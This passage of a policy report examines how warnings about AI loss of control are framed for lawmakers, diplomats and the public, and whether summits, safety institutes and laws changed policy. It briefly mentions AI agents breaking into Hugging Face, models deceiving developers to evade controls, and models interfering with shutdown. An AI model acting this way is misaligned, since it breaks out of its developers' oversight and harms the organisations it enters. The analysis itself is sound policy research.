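Legislators have been more willing to sign a statement about extinction than political professionals expected. When ControlAI first showed its statement to British MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign a text containing the word, but more than 100 parliamentarians later did. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a ControlAI adviser, explains that if she asserts that AI could cause extinction, she has to prove it herself. Instead she hands over the 2023 extinction statement and lets the member read the list of signatories. About a third of those she had met by May 2025 signed ControlAI's statement. That statement also mentions economic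 growth and national security, and members who accept a briefing may be unusually open-minded, so the signatures don't show that the word "extinction" persuaded anyone.

Other audiences find the word "extinction" off-putting. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords has called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated. It also objects that when rich countries rank extinction first, they attract investment to AI while ignoring people who are already suffering. A diplomat from a poorer country might well agree with that objection.

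Describing AI risk as a national security problem brings in ministries with money, trained staff and legal powers. The description can include loss of control, as when Britain's technology secretary told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. But officials who use this language are usually thinking of enemies and rivals. In June 2026 Trump put "security" in the title of an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), but opened it by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

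Almost everyone can support human control because the term is so vague. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable where the Republican John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had judged this immoral. He wanted human control so that soldiers could still fire, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons want it in order to prevent machines from firing.

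Documented incidents have the widest appeal across parties. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that American lawmakers in both parties were proposing measures amid concern that developers were losing control of frontier models. But an incident shows only what today's systems do, so an official can accept every fact about the Hugging Face breach and conclude only that the company needs better security.

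### Message tests on the public

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the most direct comparison of two of these descriptions. In late July 2026 and again in August, the research firm had focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts favouring safety rules. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had not heard of, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

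The size of that effect is unknown, because Engagious published neither scores nor the number of participants. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, the result suggests that company heads are poor messengers to conservatives, and that an actual event helps make a future danger believable.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential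 risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers they have never experienced, but their survey did not test these explanations. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, but they are less likely to be biased towards this finding because it is awkward for much of their own movement.

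People can agree with a message even if it comes last in such a ranking. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Voters can therefore think extinction deserves attention but care more about their jobs, and a minister who watches polls will notice that priority.

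### Evidence on legislators and diplomats

The best experiment on politicians predates ChatGPT. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested how American state legislators respond to emails about AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan think tank to send each of about 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

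Emails containing expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% relative to the control email, and emails containing stories raised it by 34%. Legislators responded equally to ethical and economic themes, regardless of party. Loss of control was not among the themes, and a legislator who clicks on a link may not vote for a law. Still, the experiment suggests that advocates can get politicians' attention with an ethical concern without presenting it as an economic one.

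That may be less true now that AI has become a partisan subject in Washington. Early bipartisan agreement no longer looked secure, so Schiff has since worked on *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of AI laws. Other surveys of officials have mostly covered particular uses of AI. For example, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions an earlier survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

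No published experiment appears to have tested these descriptions on diplomats. Results from tests on the public may not apply to them, because diplomats work from instructions and have to find words that other governments will sign. A message about jobs might win votes in Ohio, but governments would probably pass the subject to their labour ministries. The best available evidence is the wording diplomats have accepted, which favours describing the risk in terms of human control and documented incidents. The leaders used both in the Call for Control.

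### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Critics who make this argument fear that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from discrimination, surveillance and job losses, and that this suits the companies responsible for those harms.

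*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

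The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

- In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the large number of comparisons, this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.051).
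- The third experiment, with 4,800 people, was meant in part to check the earlier results. The difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones. The study is strong evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about discrimination or misinformation, but it did not test the effect of years of coverage or the responses of governments. Fitting both kinds of harm into a two-day summit programme is harder than worrying about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes individual concern from institutional priorities, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

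*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the causal steps in the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in AI and worry about extinction rose together. Even if the warnings increased investment, that need not have reduced work on present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract governments. The summits also give reason to doubt the argument, since the Paris hosts dropped the subject of extinction without giving much more time to present harms.

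### Does alarm speed up a race?

Warnings can backfire if governments hear mainly that the technology is powerful. A government told that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it must build the technology before its rivals do. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt is a precedent. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted at German interest, and it helped to start the American effort to build an atomic bomb.

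Trump's response in September 2026 looks like a case of this. On 14 September, according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the United States must not lose a technological race with China. Two weeks later he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He wrote in the order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He had accepted the advocates' claim that AI would be immensely powerful but rejected their warning that people might not be able to control it.

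Still, the warnings probably did not cause Trump's position. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) points out that Trump had wanted faster AI development from the start. The Hindustan Times reported that the order was also meant to improve AI's public image amid a domestic backlash over jobs and electricity prices. Trump also did not dismiss the warnings entirely. When he repeated the word "hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, he added that "we have to be careful", according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*.

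Chinese officials objected to being described as the danger. On the day of Trump's posts, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that his remarks followed Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Amodei had also called for slower development that weekend. Guo did not deny that AI could escape control. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop it "getting out of control". An advocate who asks for both a slowdown and a lead over China in the same speech should therefore expect Beijing to respond to the call for a lead.

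The main reply to the race argument is that fear of losing control should make states more willing to stop. A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the other stakes. A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own, shows why the content of a warning matters. Suppose a state that races has a probability p of winning a prize worth W, and suffers a loss L if its rival wins. There is also a probability q that someone loses control, at a cost C. Compared with a halt that binds both sides, racing pays only if:

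(1 − q) × [pW − (1 − p)L] > qC

A warning makes a halt more attractive if it raises a government's estimate of the probability of losing control of AI (q) or of the harm that would follow (C). A warning that raises the expected gain from winning the race (W) makes racing more attractive. If a warning doubles W, C and the expected loss from a rival's victory (L) together, it does not change which option looks better. The halt must also bind both sides, because a state that stops alone could still lose the race to its rival and be harmed when the rival loses control of its system.

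*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that governments have come to see the cost as higher, and cites the Bletchley Declaration and the network of safety institutes agreed in Seoul. That evidence is weaker, because the later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave the subject less attention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the danger without glorifying the prize, warning that without cooperation between the superpowers "AI itself wins the race". By the calculation above, this is the right emphasis, because a state that cannot control its system does not gain W.

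### What the new name does to the debate

Trump's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" also makes it harder for advocates to explain which AI they mean. Researchers and campaigners reserve "superintelligence" for something far more capable than today's AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban its development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under the American government's new usage, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on every chatbot. Diplomats could also sign a text about "risks from super intelligence" that covers only deepfakes.

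The order covers official correspondence, websites and policy documents, but not existing regulations, and other governments have kept their own terms. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling the new name "just marketing". Advocates can avoid the confusion by describing the system they mean, such as one that improves itself without human approval, as the Beijing scientists' statement did in 2024.

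### When security services take over

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present a subject as a threat to survival and so justify handling it outside normal politics. Intelligence agencies then take over, classify the evidence and exclude outsiders. This would especially harm work on loss of control, because scientists need to compare incidents across companies and countries.

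There are signs of this in both leading AI powers. Under the American framework of June 2026, the responsible agencies are to develop a secret benchmark for deciding what counts as a frontier model. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will tell developers and researchers the result "as appropriate". In China, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September for tighter government oversight of AI. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* notes that he put political security at the centre and focused on disinformation, cyberattacks and espionage by foreign powers.

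Chen's article shows the more likely drawback of describing the risk as a security matter, which is that officials turn from loss of control to misuse by enemies. The article is weak evidence that warnings about loss of control caused this change, because Chen was worried about something else. The American framework also came before the July disclosures. Debate has not closed either, since company heads and scientists discussed loss of control at a public Security Council meeting ten days after Chen's article.

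Advocates of a security approach can reply that some secrecy is necessary, because companies could train a model to do well on a published benchmark. Security agencies also have the authority to demand answers, which a science ministry may lack. The agencies could keep the test questions secret but publish the threshold, the results and the number of incidents, which would let outside scientists and other governments check their conclusions.

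### When a declaration takes the place of action

A minister who has signed a declaration can tell voters and journalists that the government has dealt with the problem, which can close what Kingdon calls the policy window. A strong warning may make this more likely if it creates pressure to announce something within days, because governments can produce only a statement that fast.

The Seoul ministers' promise of shared risk thresholds, which the Paris summit did not deliver, fits this pattern. But nobody can observe what governments would have done without the declaration, and they might have done nothing. Velasco and colleagues give an opposing example. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has legal backing, built on voluntary commitments made at the early summits.

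When advocates ask for a specific measure, governments find it harder to offer a declaration instead. One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. In the first round of dial tests, participants supported six specific measures, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such measures to "more regulation" in general. An advocate may therefore be able to win support for a reporting rule without first persuading people that AI could cause human extinction.

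### When predictions fail

Advocates who predict a disaster by a certain date lose credibility if the date passes without one. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputed two publications from that year that he says claimed superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Such strong predictions are easy to ridicule. After Jacob Coxon's extinction warning in September 2026, Trump told the UN that the same people had said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" because of global warming.

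According to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, the UN's 2018 climate report said that warming might pass 1.5°C in 12 years, not that everyone would die. An accurate forecast can therefore reduce trust once other people have simplified it. Careful wording offers some protection, but it can't stop a politician from deliberately distorting the forecast.

There is little evidence that trust has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 to 2025 in which concern about loss of control held steady at around 60%, although other polls showed declining worry about AI harms. After Trump's posts, ITPro cited a University of Maryland study in which 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI. The "hoax" label had not yet divided voters on that question, though it may do so if Republican politicians repeat it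 for long enough.

Advocates have two ways to limit the damage, and both have drawbacks. They can give a probability, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did. No single outcome would prove him wrong, so officials cannot check whether he is a good forecaster. Or they can predict what AI will be able to do in the near future. Scientists in London made such a forecast about cyberattacks in April 2026, and governments will be able to judge it in the spring of 2027.

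## Does reaching the agenda change policy?

Ministers sometimes sign a declaration and then do nothing more, so counting declarations cannot show what advocates have achieved. A better question is whether governments and companies later acted differently than they otherwise would have.

### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to answer that question for a particular policy:

1. Timing: the policy came after loss of control reached the agenda. A summit cannot have caused something that a government had already done, though it may have enlarged or protected it.
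2. Documented link: an official text cites the meeting or repeats its wording, or someone who took part in the decision has explained the connection.
3. Counterfactual: without the meeting, the policy would probably not have happened, or would have come later or in another form.
4. Durability: the policy is still in force, and still does the same job, after a change of government or a loss of interest.

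The easiest test of whether a summit changed policy is whether the policy came afterwards. AI policies adopted since the Bletchley summit in November 2023 pass this test, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which would have pushed governments to act even if Rishi Sunak had never held a summit. It is hardest to tell whether governments would have adopted the same policies without the summit, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

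Researchers can sometimes use statistics to estimate what would have happened without an agreement. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* did this for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. The researchers projected the earlier trend in cigarette consumption beyond that year, compared it with actual consumption, and found no sign that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline. They were testing the effect of the treaty itself, and there is good evidence that policies such as tobacco taxes and smoking bans work where governments carry them out.

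Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because there is no yearly measure of how well people control AI systems and the summits began only three years ago. Assessing the AI cases therefore requires judgement, which can start from the record of other treaties and summit promises.

### How often treaties work

Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Toronto, led the broadest study of whether treaties achieve their aims, published in 2022 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. He describes the method in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, and pooled the results of the 82 more rigorous ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but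 treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports a comparison of treaties outside trade and finance, with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. This is discouraging for people worried about loss of control, because nearly everything governments have discussed since 2023, such as incident reports, published safety frameworks and outside evaluators, is a form of transparency or oversight.

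Treaties also seemed to have less effect as the number of negotiating countries grew. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. They found measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD or the World Trade Organization, but not for those negotiated through UN agencies. These findings suggest that a treaty negotiated by a small group of AI powers would have more effect than one negotiated in the General Assembly. But economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the difference between forums may be due more to the subject of the treaties than to the forum.

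Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the study, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them for violating the terms.

Studies that measured a treaty's effects from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, a summit text that never becomes law could still have an effect. But the pattern could also arise because governments sign when they have already decided to change.

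The study also has limits. Failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none, and the research on some treaties is poor. To combine different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A huge study of a tiny effect can therefore count for more than a small study of a large one. Averages also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Still, the AI summits have produced no treaties, only voluntary texts, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to achieve more than treaties do.

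### How well governments keep summit promises

Summit promises are a closer comparison. Since 1996 a group based at the University of Toronto has scored whether G7 members keep their promises, and a sister group does the same for the G20. For each promise, a member gets +1 for keeping it, 0 for keeping it partly or still working on it, and −1 for failing. The groups convert the average score S to a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

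van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The average was +0.61, or 80%. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 13 of 174 promises and arrived at +0.40, or 70%.

These percentages make the record look better than it is, because a government that starts work on every promise and finishes none still scores 50%. In the individual scores, G7 members fully kept a promise in 106 of 160 cases, about two thirds, and G20 members did so in 135 of 272, about half.

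Under the groups' rulebook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), assessors choosing which promises to check must put importance first. They may also consider whether members can keep a promise within a year and whether reliable information exists. That probably favours easy promises, which would raise the scores. But assessors must record a failure when they find no evidence about a member, which lowers the scores.

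The bigger problem for the counterfactual test is that the manual does not require "strict causality" between a promise and what a government later does, so a member that fulfils a promise by chance can still count as having kept it. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and scored 88%. Most of them would surely have spent that money without a summit.

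Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a more general version of this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing that states often comply with treaties because they have written treaties that ask for little more than they would do anyway. Conversely, *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that a rule states often break may still change their behaviour. A government that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by a third has failed to comply, but it has done far more than one that promised nothing and did nothing.

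The scores also don't measure whether a promise was worth keeping. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Commentary on the report "Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation"* made this point in 2013 about an earlier G20 assessment, and described cases where carrying out a G20 decision would be undesirable. The G20 itself does little to fill this gap. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised Brazil's presidency, complained that governments had not kept the promise they made at their Los Cabos summit to make their accounting "open and transparent".

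The scores in the two reports fit the common-sense view that new leaders feel less bound by their predecessors' communiqués. The Biden administration made the American promises at Rio in November 2024 and left office two months later. Under President Trump, the United States then scored 27% on those promises, the lowest of any G20 member. It scored 73% on the G7 promises of June 2025, which Trump's own government had made. The summits covered different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

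Wording and follow-up may help governments keep their promises. *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* found that members were more likely to keep promises when leaders used strongly binding language and ministers also met on the subject. That study relies on the same Toronto scores, and leaders may choose binding language for promises they already intend to keep. None of the 33 promises scored in the two compliance reports concerns control of AI.

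### The safety institutes

Supporters of the summits often cite the AI safety institutes as their most solid result. Velasco and colleagues, for instance, list the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements. The British case fails part of the timing test, because the government created the taskforce that became the institute six months before Bletchley. At that point, the taskforce was meant to promote industry as much as safety. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a body that would accelerate British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

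That purpose changed as the summit approached. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, a week before the summit (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). On the summit's second day, the government launched the institute and said it would put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would study risks up to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

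The idea of government testing did not come from the summit, and the taskforce influenced the summit as well. Its researchers opened the meeting with demonstrations of what AI systems could do, according to the UK government's later progress report. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives another cause, the release of ChatGPT, which it calls "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Britain would therefore probably have had a testing team without the summit. The summit better explains the institute's foreign partners, its public support from company heads, and the promise of access to unreleased models, but it gave the institute no power to insist on that access. Donelan told the committee that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

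Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute at almost the same time, in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI two days earlier, after months of preparation, so his government would probably have set up a testing body in some form even without the summit. The summit determined when the institute was announced and gave it a British counterpart.

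Both institutes then survived governments that disliked the word "safety". In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, but not loss of control. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Later events support their claims. In 2026 the institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and his government has asked it for new international standards.

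In June 2025 Trump's government renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and all five leading American developers had agreed to let it test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes CAISI's main job, testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as largely unchanged. CAISI adds that companies often give its staff versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that it can test in classified settings.

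CAISI is also fragile. Tom's Hardware reports that it has no permanent legal standing, and that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as its director after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Its public list of dangers does not include a system escaping its developers' control. CAISI has lasted, but it is hard to tell how much of its work concerns loss of control.

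The strongest argument for the summits is the international network of these institutes, which leaders agreed on in Seoul and no government could have created alone. Belfield listed 11 members in September 2024: Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU. China never joined. The members first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 they too dropped "safety" from the name, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members can compare methods and run joint tests, but they cannot require any company to hand over a model.

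### What companies did after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to assess because they had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and 20 companies had accepted the commitments by then. In March 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 that had published one. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the eight missing from its list.

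Judging by the dates, the promise seems to have made a difference to some companies and little to others. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit, so Seoul mostly confirmed what those three were already doing, as Downs and his co-authors would have predicted. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025, within days of the deadline they shared. Since these five companies compete with one another, the deadline is the most likely reason they published when they did.

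The 12 frameworks were poor. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A young industry was bound to do badly on such demanding standards, so the ranking is less informative than the gaps in particular documents. The first version of xAI's framework, for example, was a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised to revise it within three months but took about six.

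Some companies have since weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protections. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a more powerful model unless it had adequate protections ready. The pledge that replaced it depended partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. Both changes weaken the Seoul promise that mattered most for loss of control, which was not to develop a model at all if its risks could not be contained.

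In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Seoul text had not specifically asked for this.

The commitments also gave outsiders promises to cite when criticising companies. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model before publishing the details of its safety tests. Google denied breaking them. No official had to answer the letter, but Google could have ignored it more easily if it had signed nothing.

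### Laws that name loss of control

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest documented link between a summit and a law. Recital 110, one of its introductory paragraphs, lists dangers that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. It refers to "international approaches" that have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act five weeks after the Bletchley summit and finished the text in the following months.

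The EU would have regulated these companies without the Bletchley summit, however. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and by June 2023 both the European Parliament and the member states wanted it to cover general-purpose models. Without the summit, though, the Act's list of dangers might not have included control in those words.

A recital is not binding, but this one helped shape the code of practice that experts completed in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control. Bengio, who leads the scientific report that Bletchley commissioned, chaired one of the four groups that drafted it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches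 since August 2026, so in the EU a phrase from a voluntary declaration has ended up close to stage 5, obligations that others can check.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has weaker ties to diplomacy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The framework must address catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

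Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, except that California can enforce it. The link between the two is indirect. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report drew on the International AI Safety Report among many other sources. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, published his first outline in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. California would very likely have passed a law of this kind even without the summits.

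SB 53's definitions are also narrower than they first look. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So although SB 53 names loss of control, it may not have required a report of the best-known case.

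State laws have multiplied since then. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), attributes this to more powerful models and the recent breaches. It notes that several states now require transparency plans or incident reports, Illinois requires safety audits, and California has begun to validate AI auditors. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so how long they last may depend on the courts.

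### The White House Accord

The American government's response to the summer's breaches was a voluntary framework for testing frontier models' hacking abilities. Trump had ordered it in June 2026, before the breaches. The White House finished it in early August, weeks after the breaches became public, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government had still not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

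On 29 September, six days after the Security Council's meeting, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
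2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The phrase "loss of control" is not among these, but the incident at Hugging Face did involve a model entering systems in unintended ways. The Accord also covers Google and Meta, which later declined to sign President Macron's Paris Call. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

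It passes the timing test, but there is no documented link to the UN or the summits. Infosecurity Magazine connects its wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. A week earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any global scheme. It also had a domestic precedent. Biden obtained the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023, before Bletchley, so American presidents evidently do not need a summit to ask AI companies for promises.

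The Accord does have dates. Officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and announced these milestones, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

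The December milestone should be easy to reach. Crowell & Moring points out that many developers already have internal safety teams, and a company can hire an auditor in days. Deciding what the auditor may look at is harder. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could each hire a different firm to check different things. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and write standards together, but plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to slow development. Nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a date. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law.

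### The verdicts

The last row of this table is the incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026. Loss of control probably had some part in it, since uncontrollable agents were among the dangers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss. But their trade negotiators made the deal, and the risk of mistaking a breach for an attack was reason enough to set up a hotline.

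| Policy | Did it come after? | Documented link | Would it have happened anyway? | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Partly; the taskforce came first | Yes, to Bletchley | A testing team, yes; a permanent body with foreign partners, perhaps not | Yes, under a new name and two changes of prime minister |
| American institute | At the same moment | Partial | Probably, in some form | Yes, but without a legal basis |
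| Network of institutes | Yes | Yes, to Seoul | Probably not | Yes, without "safety" in its name |
| Company safety frameworks | Nine of the 12 did | Yes, to Seoul's deadline | Three already existed; most others would have come later or never | Partly; companies have weakened some, while EU and Californian law now back them |
| EU AI Act and code | The wording did; the proposal did not | Yes, to Bletchley's wording | The law, yes; the wording, probably not | Yes |
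| California's SB 53 | Yes, but its first outline did not | Indirect | Probably | So far |
| White House Accord | Yes | None found; the link is to the breaches | Probably | Too early to tell |
| US-China incident channel | Yes | Partial | Unclear | Too early; no public sign that it is working |

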